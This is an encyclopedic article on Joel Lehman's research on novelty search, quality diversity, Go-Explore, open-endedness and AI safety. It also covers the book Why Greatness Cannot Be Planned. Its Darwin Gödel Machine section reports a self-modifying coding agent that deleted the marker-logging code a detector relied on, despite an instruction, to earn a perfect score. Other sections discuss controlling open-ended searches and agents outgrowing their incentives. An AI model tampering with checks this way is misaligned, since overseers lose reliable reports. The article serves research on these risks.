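# Joel Lehman's influence and collaborations in open-endedness and AI safety

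## Novelty search and the algorithms that grew from it

Joel Lehman is a machine learning researcher who, with Kenneth Stanley, invented novelty search, a method that searches for solutions to a problem by rewarding difference instead of progress. He wrote his doctoral dissertation, *Evolution Through The Search For Novelty* (2012), under Stanley at the University of Central Florida. He was then a postdoc at UT Austin before joining the faculty of the IT University of Copenhagen, according to UT Austin's page *Joel Lehman*. According to Stochastic Labs' residency profile, also titled *Joel Lehman*, he was the first employee of Geometric Intelligence, a company Uber bought, then a founding member of Uber AI Labs, and later a research scientist at OpenAI, where he co-led the Open-Endedness team. His ideas spread through joint research, a popular book he wrote with Stanley, the algorithms that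 grew out of novelty search, and anecdotes and essays read by people in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

### Why a goal can mislead a search

An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps some of the results to copy again. Digital evolution is the broader name for copying, variation and selection inside a computer. Most evolutionary algorithms select which candidates to keep using a fitness function, a score that usually measures progress towards a goal.

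That score can mislead the search. Suppose a program breeds robots to get through a maze and scores each one by how close it finishes to the exit. A robot that runs into a dead end beside the exit scores very well, and its copies take over the population. Every route that leads out now begins with a drop in the score. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call an objective like this deceptive because following it step by step leads the search into dead ends. They compare it to a finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart tightens the trap and you have to push them together first. The push is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, often without resembling it.

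Deception differs from specification gaming. A deceived search gets stuck with a poor score, while a search that games its specification earns an excellent score by satisfying the literal wording of its objective without achieving what the designer wanted.

Stanley, by contrast, came to the problem after reaching a good result he had not aimed for. His research group ran a website called Picbreeder, which shows visitors a set of computer-generated images, lets them choose some as parents and produces altered offspring. Visitors can also start from a picture that someone else has bred. In their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman recount that Stanley started from a picture that looked like an alien's face. After some generations the eyes had moved down the image until they resembled wheels, and he was breeding a car from a picture that nobody who wanted a car would have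 chosen.

One picture is only an anecdote, but it suggested something to test. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley later cited both Picbreeder and novelty search as reasons to ask whether fixing an objective in advance has hidden drawbacks. Biological evolution, which also has no final target, is the usual example of open-endedness, the capacity of a process to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed end point. Lehman told Qiu and Albrecht in *Joel Lehman, OpenAI* that a single run of evolution has produced all the diversity of life, including humans.

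### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, first described the algorithm, and their 2011 paper gives the full account. It changes little in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm except the score:

1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour description, the measurements used to compare what two candidates do. For a robot in a maze this can simply be where it ends up.
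2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates.
3. Take the average distance to those *k* neighbours as the candidate's novelty score.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score exceeds a threshold.
5. Copy the highest-scoring candidates with random changes, and start again.

In symbols, the score of a candidate *x* with nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ is

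ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Take *k* = 2 and an archive holding three end points, (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). A robot that ends at (1,1) lies at distance 1 from two of them and about 1.41 from the third, so it scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1. A robot that ends at (4,0) has its nearest neighbours at distances 3 and 4 and scores 3.5. The second robot has more offspring, wherever the exit happens to be. (In their experiments Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15 and used squared distances, which favour outliers even more.)

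The program still checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but uses the result only to end the search. The archive keeps the population from returning to places it has already visited.

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search can solve problems because the world limits how many ways there are to behave. A two-legged robot can fall over in a few ways, and once the archive holds those, the only way left to score as novel is to stay upright a little longer. Many controllers also lead to the same end point, so there are far fewer behaviours than controllers.

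### The maze and the walking robot

In the 2011 experiments, Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot. They used NEAT, an existing method that starts with simple networks and gradually adds nodes and connections. One version rewarded closeness to the exit, one rewarded novelty of the end point, and a control assigned fitness at random. All other settings were identical. They then tried a harder task, in which a three-dimensional walking robot had 15 simulated seconds to get as far as it could. They described its behaviour by its position at every second.

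| Task | Novelty search | Fitness-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 40 runs each | 40 solved | 40 solved | 21 solved |
| Hard maze, 40 runs each | 39 solved | 3 solved | 4 solved |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed, 100 runs each | 5 solved | 2 solved | not tested |
| Walking robot, 50 runs each | 4.04 m on average | 2.88 m on average | not tested |

Novelty search and fitness-based search both always solved the medium maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 for fitness-based search. The hard maze result is the striking one, because fitness-based search did no better than chance. The walking results were less one-sided, and novelty search varied considerably from run to run, but its best walker covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 for the best fitness-based walker.

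These results cover two tasks and one kind of competing method, and Lehman and Stanley explicitly warn against reading them as proof that novelty search is "better". They also report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret independently replicated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. Searching for novelty alone again found solutions fastest, while combining novelty with fitness found more exact ones.

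The row with the missing walls shows where novelty search breaks down. Once the robot could leave the maze, it could keep earning novelty scores by stopping at slightly different spots in the empty space outside, without learning anything about corridors. This is the standard complaint, that novelty search wanders when the space of behaviours is large. But in another test, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, which gave a description of 400 numbers, and performance in the enclosed maze did not drop significantly. At least in mazes, a supply of easy, pointless novelty seems to hurt the method more than the number of measurements does.

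Another objection is that somebody has to choose the behaviour description. Lehman and Stanley grant that it must fit the task, and the choice strongly affected their results. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so that robots in different corners could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. The robot's end point was a good choice because the task is to reach a particular place. Some knowledge of the problem therefore enters through the description, even though the score no longer measures progress toward the goal.

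There is also a theoretical worry that novelty search, in the limit, amounts to sampling behaviours uniformly. Because the score is always higher in thinly visited regions, an ideal search run for long enough would spread its candidates evenly over every behaviour it can reach. The end points that Lehman and Stanley plot from typical runs are indeed spread more evenly than those of fitness-based search. This is less serious than it sounds, because nobody can draw a behaviour at random directly. A program can only alter a network, run it and record where the robot goes, and random selection of networks did badly. Still, even coverage is hopeless in a vast space where good solutions are rare, although it works well in a small enclosed maze.

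### Local competition and MAP-Elites

An obvious fix is to reward quality as well, but diversity soon disappears if all candidates compete on one score. Mouret and Clune (2015) recount in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that Lehman and Stanley, in a second 2011 paper, compared this to making butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers on speed. Their solution was local competition, in which each candidate gets one score for novelty and another for how well it performs relative to its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour. A fast creature of a slow kind can therefore still do well. This was an early example of what researchers now call quality diversity, a family of algorithms that look for many different solutions, each good of its kind.

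Mouret and Jeff Clune simplified the idea into MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution found in each cell of a grid of behaviours. The user picks a few measurements, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into intervals. After a random start, the program repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, copies its solution with a change, measures the result and finds the cell where it belongs. The new solution stays if that cell is empty or holds a worse one. The algorithm needs no nearest-neighbour calculation or separate population, because the grid replaces both.

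In their main comparison, Mouret and Clune evolved small networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, with 20 runs per method. MAP-Elites beat ordinary evolution, local competition and random sampling on all four of their measures, including the quality of the single best network, which is the only thing ordinary evolution is designed to maximise. They called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo every experiment, so the margins should be treated with some caution. The elites' family trees are perhaps more interesting. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen elites, they found ancestors in many distant regions of the grid, much as the car on Picbreeder descended from a face.

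In the best-known example, Antoine Cully, Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Mouret used MAP-Elites to give a six-legged robot a range of gaits, so that it could switch to another if a leg broke. Their grid sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. One cell was for walking without any foot touching the ground, which looked impossible. In simulation, the algorithm found a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and many colleagues later included the story in their collection of anecdotes about digital evolution. The result resembles specification gaming, although here the researchers had asked for every combination of foot contact, and the unexpected gait was useful to them.

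MAP-Elites answers part of the earlier criticism. Its grid limits wandering fairly well, because the number of cells is finite and a robot that stops at a new spot within a filled cell gains nothing unless it also performs better. Even coverage, previously an embarrassment, becomes the goal, and solutions compete on quality within each cell. But MAP-Elites doesn't solve the problem of choosing a behaviour description. That choice is left to the user, which is presented as a feature, and a grid with many dimensions soon has too many cells to fill. Lehman kept returning to this problem. UT Austin lists a 2016 paper he wrote with Elliot Meyerson and Risto Miikkulainen on learning behaviour descriptions, and ML Anthology's *Lehman, Joel* lists two of his papers from 2024 that bring human and AI feedback into quality diversity.

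The evidence of influence at this step is very strong. Mouret and Clune write that local competition inspired MAP-Elites, and they describe in detail what MAP-Elites takes from it and how it differs. Researchers have since applied quality diversity in many other fields, including the safety testing of language models.

### Language models that write the variations

All these algorithms depend on random changes, which are especially bad at improving computer programs because almost any random edit breaks the code. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced random edits with edits proposed by a language model. The model had learned from records of how programmers changed files on the code-sharing site GitHub. Given a program and a short instruction such as "Small change to make_walker function", it proposed a plausible edit.

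In a small test, the researchers planted up to five bugs in a short function and had each method try to repair it in a single step. With all five bugs present, conventional random mutation failed in 100,000 attempts, while the model could still produce a correct program.

The main experiment put the model inside MAP-Elites. Each candidate was a Python program that built a two-dimensional walking machine out of masses and springs, and the grid sorted the machines by height, width and mass into 1,728 cells (12 × 12 × 12). Each run started from one mediocre hand-written program and made about a million evaluations. Most runs filled nearly the whole grid, though some starting programs spread much more slowly than others. The walkers then provided training data, where none had existed before, for a new model that could design a machine to suit a given terrain.

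Lehman and his colleagues saw this as a step towards open-endedness. They distinguished weak open-endedness, where discoveries continue for a while and then level off, from strong open-endedness, where a visitor returning after a million years would still find the results growing more interesting. They wrote that no algorithm of the time came close to the strong kind.

Google DeepMind made combining language models with evolution famous with AlphaEvolve. The system keeps a database of programs, shows some of them to a language model, asks for improvements, runs the results through an automatic evaluator and stores the promising ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best general method had needed 49. AlphaEvolve also matched the best known constructions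 on about three quarters of more than 50 mathematical problems and beat them on about a fifth. A scheduling rule it wrote recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. A year later, Google's *Find out how AlphaEvolve has gone from research to solving real-life problems* reported that it was also being used for error correction in DNA sequencing.

AlphaEvolve has a documented link to Lehman's novelty search, but only through MAP-Elites. Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's database as inspired by a combination of MAP-Elites and island models, which let several populations evolve side by side. They name FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, as the direct predecessor and cite "Evolution through Large Models" among related efforts, but they do not cite novelty search. Their experiments also don't show how much the ideas taken from MAP-Elites contribute. Results got worse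 when they switched off evolution altogether, but they did not test removing only the diversity mechanism. AlphaEvolve also tries to raise a score that its user supplies, whereas novelty search was designed to work without such a score.

*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative to AlphaEvolve that matches or beats its reported results on five of nine benchmarks, uses an island model for its search. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studies how evolution driven by language models converges, and cites "Evolution through Large Models". *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to a form of encryption that allows calculation on encrypted data, and names MAP-Elites and island models as the techniques that preserve variety. It gives program length and complexity as examples of the measurements involved. These describe how the code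 is written, whereas Lehman and Stanley's maze robots had to differ in what they did.

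## Work with Stanley, Soros, Clune and Ecoffet on open-ended AI and its safety

Novelty search and MAP-Elites both eventually run out of new things to find, because a maze has a limited number of places to end up in and a grid has a limited number of cells to fill. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) started from this limit in their essay *Open-endedness* and asked machine learning researchers to treat open-endedness as a grand challenge on a par with AI. Lisa Soros works on artificial life, which tries to recreate lifelike processes in computers and other media.

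### The 2017 essay

An ordinary machine learning program stops once it has solved its problem, whereas evolution on Earth is still producing new forms of life after several billion years. The three authors wrote that nobody could explain the difference and that few people were trying to.

They expected the problem to be solvable because a process can be simpler than its products. Evolution built a brain with trillions of connections, but a description of evolution may be much shorter than a description of the brain. It is reasonable to hope that the program could be short, but running it could still take an enormous amount of computation, since natural evolution took place across a whole planet.

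What novelty search lacks, on their account, is a way to create new problems. Trees evolved as one solution to the problem of surviving, and then made possible the giraffe's way of life. A robot in a maze changes nothing for the next robot. Soros and Stanley had proposed four conditions for open-ended evolution in 2014:

1. An individual must meet some nontrivial minimal criterion before it can reproduce.
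2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting that criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. Nothing may limit, in principle, how large and complex individuals can become.

The essay presents these as an example of how researchers in the field think, and Stanley had already relaxed the third. He and Jonathan Brant had also built an algorithm in which mazes evolve alongside the robots that solve them, so each new maze is a new problem.

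POET pairs each agent with an evolving obstacle course and sometimes moves agents between courses. Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune, Stanley and others wrote a 2020 paper on an enhanced version (listed in ML Anthology). In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report that POET's agents eventually solve courses that direct optimisation cannot. They add that POET will level off once its agents can handle every terrain its settings allow.

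The 2017 essay also touches on AI safety. Researchers usually try to write human values into a powerful AI's objective. Stanley, Lehman and Soros suggested that it might be easier to learn which environments encourage such values to evolve, since open-ended evolution produced human values. Evolution also produced human cruelty, so their suggestion requires an explanation of which conditions lead to which values. Lehman returned to this problem in 2020.

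### Go-Explore and OMNI

In the meantime, Lehman, Stanley and Clune worked with Adrien Ecoffet and Joost Huizinga at Uber AI on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for success. The method does badly when rewards are rare or misleading. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, blamed two failings. Algorithms lose track of promising places, and the random actions they use for exploring stop them from getting back there. Their alternative, Go-Explore, keeps an archive and repeats five steps:

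1. Pick a state from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way.
3. Explore from there, for instance by taking random actions.
4. Assign every state met along the way to a cell, which groups similar states.
5. Add states in new cells to the archive, and replace an old entry if the new route to its cell scores higher or is shorter.

The archive resembles the one in MAP-Elites, but its cells hold places to return to instead of styles of behaviour. For Atari games, the program formed cells by shrinking the screen image until similar frames looked the same. This eases the old problem of having to choose a behaviour description for each task.

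In the main experiments, Go-Explore returned to a state by reloading a saved copy of the game, which a robot in the real world cannot do. The routes it found were also brittle, so a second phase used them as demonstrations to train a player that could cope with random disturbances.

*Go-Explore* (2019), the first version, scored over 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, a standard test of exploration, almost four times the previous record. The later version gave these average scores:

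| Game | Go-Explore | Best earlier algorithm | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Skiing | −3,660 | −10,386 | −4,336 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 30 |

Go-Explore beat the average human on all eleven difficult games and the best earlier algorithm on all but Freeway, where both algorithms reached the maximum score. Another group reached human level across the Atari games at about the same time, though under conditions that Ecoffet and colleagues considered easier. When they used human knowledge to define the cells by room, position, level and keys held, the average score in Montezuma's Revenge rose fortyfold to 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

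Go-Explore's archive records which places are new, but a new place may not be worth visiting. An agent in a rich world could keep learning forever by rearranging silverware in slightly different ways. *OMNI* (2023), by Jenny Zhang with Lehman, Stanley and Clune, argues that hand-written formulas for interestingness keep failing because agents find trivial ways to raise the score. It instead uses a language model to judge what is interesting, on the grounds that people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring.

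Their program weights each task by how fast the agent's success rate on it is changing. It then prompts the language model with a list of tasks the agent already does well, and the model labels the others interesting or boring. The program multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and converts the weights into probabilities. If two tasks start with equal weights and the model labels one boring, the agent practises the other about a thousand times as often.

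In Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, the researchers mixed 15 useful tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. OMNI did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. But the researchers had made the boring tasks by asking for useful items in larger quantities, so the language model only had to recognise repetition. It is less clear whether it could recognise a stepping stone that looks dull at first, which is what matters for open-endedness.

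Clune and Zhang later wrote *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) with Faldor and Cully. In this system, a language model writes tasks as code, and the program compares each task with the most similar ones in an archive. This is close to novelty search, but uses a model's judgment instead of a distance measure.

Ecoffet and Lehman also wrote *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), about how a learning agent should act when it is unsure which moral theory is right. It appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021.

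### Can anyone control an open-ended search?

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman asked how a creative search process affects AI safety. They published the paper at that year's Conference on Artificial Life, whose proceedings Soros co-edited. They were considering systems that might one day run their own AI research programmes. Adapting earlier work on AI safety, they separated three levels of incentive and applied them to human evolution, treating it as if somebody had started it to produce beneficial general intelligence.

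| Level | Meaning | In human evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer hopes to get, safety included | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | What the search actually selects for | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents themselves pursue | Hunger, sexual desire and other human drives |

In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive closely matches the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the incentive is more like a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good. Evolution, for example, produced intelligence by selecting for survival and reproduction. The agents' drives can then diverge from the incentives that shaped them. Hunger kept people alive when food was scarce, but in rich countries it now contributes to obesity, which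 kills more people there than starvation does.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman think it may be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives of the search that produced them, though most alignment researchers would treat such a divergence as a defect. Humans, for example, use birth control, question their own desires and build institutions with aims other than having as many children as possible. A society that cared only about reproduction would cut creativity, love and justice as inefficient. On this view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans diverged from the incentive that produced them.

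This conflicts with top-down alignment, which tries to give an AI the right objective and keep the AI pursuing it. The usual worry is that an AI told to make paperclips would turn the planet into them, even though it understood how pointless this was. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman accept that such a system seems possible. But a method that binds agents tightly to a specified objective would also rule out the kind of departure from objectives that the three researchers value in humans.

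The problem with the analogy is that humans, who approve of having outgrown natural selection, are the agents in it, whereas the designers of an open-ended AI would be in evolution's place. An AI that outgrew its training to pursue something worthless to people would fit the analogy just as well. The authors do ask whether evolved agents would respect humans, and suggest that the odds may be better if moral realism is true, meaning that there are objective moral facts a rational agent could discover. But moral realism is disputed, and even an agent that discovered such facts might not care about them, much like the paperclip maker.

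The evidence from biology on control is also mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without easing the problem they were meant to solve.

Lehman and his coauthors therefore proposed experiments on small systems, such as running a search for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random numbers. The more similar the copies' final products, the more the outcome depended on their shared history rather than on chance. Even perfect agreement would only show that the search is predictable, because every copy could arrive at the same bad result.

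Their "Selective Discovery" benchmark tests control more directly. A researcher gives MAP-Elites a list of wanted cells and a list of unwanted ones. The program has to fill the wanted cells with very good solutions without ever finding a good solution for an unwanted cell, and it can control only which solutions it copies. In a simpler version, novelty search has to find as many behaviours as it can without once testing a robot that crashes into a wall. Both versions assume that somebody can name the dangers in advance, which becomes difficult when a search keeps producing surprises.

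Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman say that they offer "few confident recommendations", and given the evidence they had, that seems right.

### From open questions to a definition

Rohin Shah made the paper the lead item of *AN 115 AI safety research problems in the AI GA framework*, an issue of his weekly Alignment Newsletter. "AI GA" refers to AI-generating algorithms, Clune's proposal to have search algorithms build general AI. Shah was glad to see the work, but expected safety research on open-ended search to closely resemble safety research on deep reinforcement learning, with harder problems and few new ones.

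OMNI cites the paper in its first sentence, but Lehman and Clune co-wrote both, so citations by other researchers are better evidence of the paper's reach. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite it, as do Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, who work at the German security institute CISPA and at Microsoft, in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025).

Hughes and colleagues also drew on Soros. Their definition of open-endedness formalises her remark that such a system surprises its observers "in a way that makes sense in retrospect". Sheth and colleagues adopt it. An observer watches a series of products, such as designs or discoveries. Let Mₜ be the observer's way of predicting after seeing the first *t* products, Aᵥ the product at time *v*, L the prediction error and E an average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

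- **Novelty:** for every *t* < *u* there is a later *v* > *u* with E[L(Mₜ, Aᵥ)] > E[L(Mₜ, Aᵤ)]. For someone who stops learning at time *t*, a less predictable product always lies ahead.
- **Learnability:** for every *t* < *u* < *v*, E[L(Mᵤ, Aᵥ)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aᵥ)]. Having seen more of the series always helps to predict what comes later.

Someone who has seen 10 products might expect an error of 0.5 when predicting the twentieth. Novelty requires that the same person would do worse on some later product, perhaps the thirty-fifth. Learnability requires that someone who has seen 30 products predicts the thirty-fifth better than someone who has seen 10. Static on a television fails the novelty condition once the viewer has learned its statistics, and a television that switches to unrelated channels at random fails the learnability condition.

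In 2024, Hughes and colleagues argued that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. By definition, it would do a wide range of things better than any human, and humans reached their current abilities through continual invention. They wrote that training on a fixed dataset is unlikely to make a system this inventive, because people seldom record how their ideas develop. The system has to try things and learn from the results.

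This is a good case that open-endedness is a promising route, but it is harder to defend the claim that it is essential, because a system could surpass people at every existing task while its own discoveries slowly levelled off. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only for a while, and put the limit for AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns tasks in a simulated world, at about a month.

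### Does a safety check expire?

Sheth and colleagues warn that, under the same definition, a safety check a system passes now may not cover what it makes later, because it will always go on to make less predictable things. The ICML 2026 version of their paper has a blunter title, *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*.

The unpredictability follows almost word for word from the definition of open-endedness. Sheth and colleagues assume that a smaller prediction error means a higher predicted probability, then restate the novelty condition in terms of probability. The definition does not imply that an open-ended system is dangerous. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. A safety check that found AlphaGo harmless would have stayed correct,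 because AlphaGo could only produce ways of playing Go. Such a check stops being valid only if the system can also produce something dangerous that the check does not catch. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply misalignment.

Their point is therefore a sensible warning, not a theorem about open-ended systems, and it also applies to any system that changes after testing. The definition does support one of their recommendations, to keep evaluating, because learnability means that an up-to-date observer predicts the next product better than one who stopped watching, although predicting a harmful product does not by itself prevent it.

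Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent ecosystem that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days. Its registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400, and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. Fast growth coincided with weak security in this case, but without a slower system for comparison, the example does not show that a trade-off was unavoidable.

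Sheth and colleagues credit Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman's 2020 paper for the idea of a tension between creativity and control. The 2025 version of their own paper reuses the earlier paper's example of human evolution, in which people's taste for sugar and use of contraception illustrate how agents acquire goals that nobody specified. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman found some hope in that divergence, but Sheth and colleagues treat it as a risk.

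Hughes and colleagues see safety as part of making open-ended systems work. If people can no longer understand what a system produces, they cannot oversee it, and by the definition it is no longer open-ended for them. This covers only some of the risk, because a product can be understandable and still dangerous, such as a recipe for a poison. Hughes and colleagues also list dual-use discoveries and specification gaming among the dangers. They disagree with Sheth and colleagues mainly about timing. Sheth and colleagues want safeguards in place before deployment, while Hughes and colleagues hope for systems that adapt to safety failures as they arise, which works only if the early failures are small enough to recover from.

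### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Clune's group has since built a system in which researchers can observe some of this. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The name refers to a theoretical machine that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. The new system replaces the proof with a test. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring, and has that agent modify itself. It then tries the modified agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

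Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. A version without the archive did worse. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, as one would expect of stepping stones under a deceptive objective. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the system as representative of open-ended self-improvement and names the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a successor.

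In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the underlying language model, which sometimes wrote that it had run a test when it had not. Their scoring program inserted special markers whenever an agent used a tool, and looked for imitations of those markers in the model's own text. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained. Another agent legitimately scored 1.67 out of 2.

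This is specification gaming, which in the 2020 paper's terms falls between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives. We can infer little from it about what the agent itself was pursuing. It also fits Shah's expectation of familiar problems, since the system was working towards a fixed score, as ordinary machine learning does. But it is a small, concrete case of a check that stopped working, because the detector depended on code that the agents could rewrite, and one of them did. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see them.

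## The book "Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned" and its readers outside AI

In May 2015, ten years before the Darwin Gödel Machine, Springer published Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a 141-page book for general readers. They argued that great human achievements also tend to have unpromising precursors, and applied the lesson of novelty search to schools, science funding and careers.

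### The argument and its limit

Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. The stepping stones to an ambitious result seldom resemble it.
2. A measure of progress towards the result therefore gives those stepping stones low marks.
3. Anyone who uses that measure to choose what to do next will pass them over.
4. People can often tell that something is new or interesting without knowing where it will lead.
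5. So ambitious discovery goes better when people follow what is interesting.

The computer is a favourite example. *Review Essay* (2026), an entry in the blog Astral Codex Ten's book review contest, points out that engineers first used vacuum tubes to detect radio signals, but ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, needed more than 18,000 of them. Someone who set out in 1900 to build a computer would have had no reason to work on radios. Harold de Vladar's 2015 review, also titled *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, retells a more extreme case, in which somebody tries to breed intelligent bacteria by giving them IQ tests. All the bacteria would fail, so the test could not identify the ones with promising descendants.

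Even if a measure of progress is misleading, interest is not necessarily a better guide. Lehman defended interest as the better guide in an interview with Daniel Reid Cahn for the podcast Thinking Machines. He said people can reliably tell whether something differs from what they have already tried, but their sense of how far they are from a solution can be unreliable.

Stanley and Lehman limit their criticism to ambitious objectives. The mathematician Reuben Hersh (2015), in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, quotes them as writing that objectives "are well and good when they are sufficiently modest". In Clearer Thinking's *AI creativity and love* (2023), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Lehman said that a researcher can aim to improve a benchmark score by 3% and succeed, but that it is unclear how anyone would set about inventing the next great neural network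 architecture. He told Cahn that the question is whether a goal is "within striking distance". A cave dweller who dreamed of a laptop would do better to forget it and find out what fire can do. Whether a goal is modest therefore depends less on the project's size or cost than on how many of its stepping stones are still missing.

### Advice for schools, funders and individuals

The book has a chapter on education. As de Vladar summarises it, schools and colleges would be better off if they stopped rating their performance by indices, because a policy that targets an indicator can raise the indicator while the underlying problem gets worse. Lehman similarly told Greenberg that students who collect test scores and club memberships to get into the best college may miss whatever they would have been unusually good at, and that a student who follows a real curiosity might even appeal more to the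 college.

Lehman recommends that science funders back proposals that split expert opinion. Suppose four reviewers score two proposals out of ten. The first gets 6 from everybody, and the second gets 10, 10, 1 and 1. A funder that goes by the average would choose the first, by 6 to 5.5. Lehman would fund the second, because agreement suggests that the reviewers already know roughly what will happen, while a split suggests that the result might surprise them.

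For individuals, the advice is to stay open to opportunities that don't fit the plan. Lehman admitted to Greenberg that this sounds a little trite, but thinks people find it hard to put into practice.

Lehman told Qiu and Albrecht in 2021 that his doctoral work had changed his whole philosophy of life. Before it, his beliefs were loosely connected and would not have stood up to much scrutiny. He had hesitated between music and computer science, expected to become a video game programmer and then lost interest in games. He learned from novelty search that succeeding at something sometimes means not pursuing it directly, at least for a while. He struggled with this idea because it went against most of what he had been taught.

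The clearest effects he described were in his research. He looks for ideas that will outlast current technology, and he is drawn to algorithms whose central insight could also change how someone lives. This is his own recollection, and he found it difficult to say what he had believed before. He also gave much of the credit to about five years of one-to-one meetings with Stanley, in which ideas he had thought profound failed under questioning, so it is hard to separate the algorithm's influence from his supervisor's.

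### How the idea travelled

The early press coverage came through Stanley. On 23 July 2015, the news site FiveThirtyEight published Christie Aschwanden's article about the book. She was a journalism fellow at the Santa Fe Institute, where Stanley was a sabbatical visitor, according to the institute's *Evolution of digital images offers insights into creativity and inspiration* (2015). Soon after reading the book, Aschwanden wrote that she now thought of moments of frustration as "prerequisites to creativity" and had "a little more faith in my messy methods".

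The institute's notice calls *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* "Kenneth Stanley's book" and credits both men with creating Picbreeder. Lehman has been careful to correct accounts that give Stanley too little credit. He told Cahn that the original insight came from something Stanley noticed on Picbreeder before Lehman was involved, and he asked Qiu to introduce Stanley as co-author. Stanley told his university, UCF (2015), that none of the theory would exist if he had not bred the car. The book's reception is therefore evidence of joint influence, though much of the public credit went to Stanley.

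Reviewers that summer were mostly friendly. Hersh was delighted that scientists who want to follow their curiosity now had experimental results to support them. An unsigned review on a University of York website, also titled *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), described the book as an argument for more exploration in management, research and education.

The idea later spread through long interviews. Stanley discussed it on The Jim Rutt Show (*Ken Stanley on Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*) and with the scientists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher on Night Science (*Why greatness cannot be planned with Kenneth Stanley*). Samuel Arbesman, scientist-in-residence at the investment firm Lux Capital, called the book "fantastic" and interviewed Stanley about how different organisations structure research. The argument has also reached Chinese readers. One of them, icecream微播报, posted a summary,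 *为什么伟大不能被计划?*, on the review site Douban, although a single post is little evidence of how widely people in China have taken up the idea.

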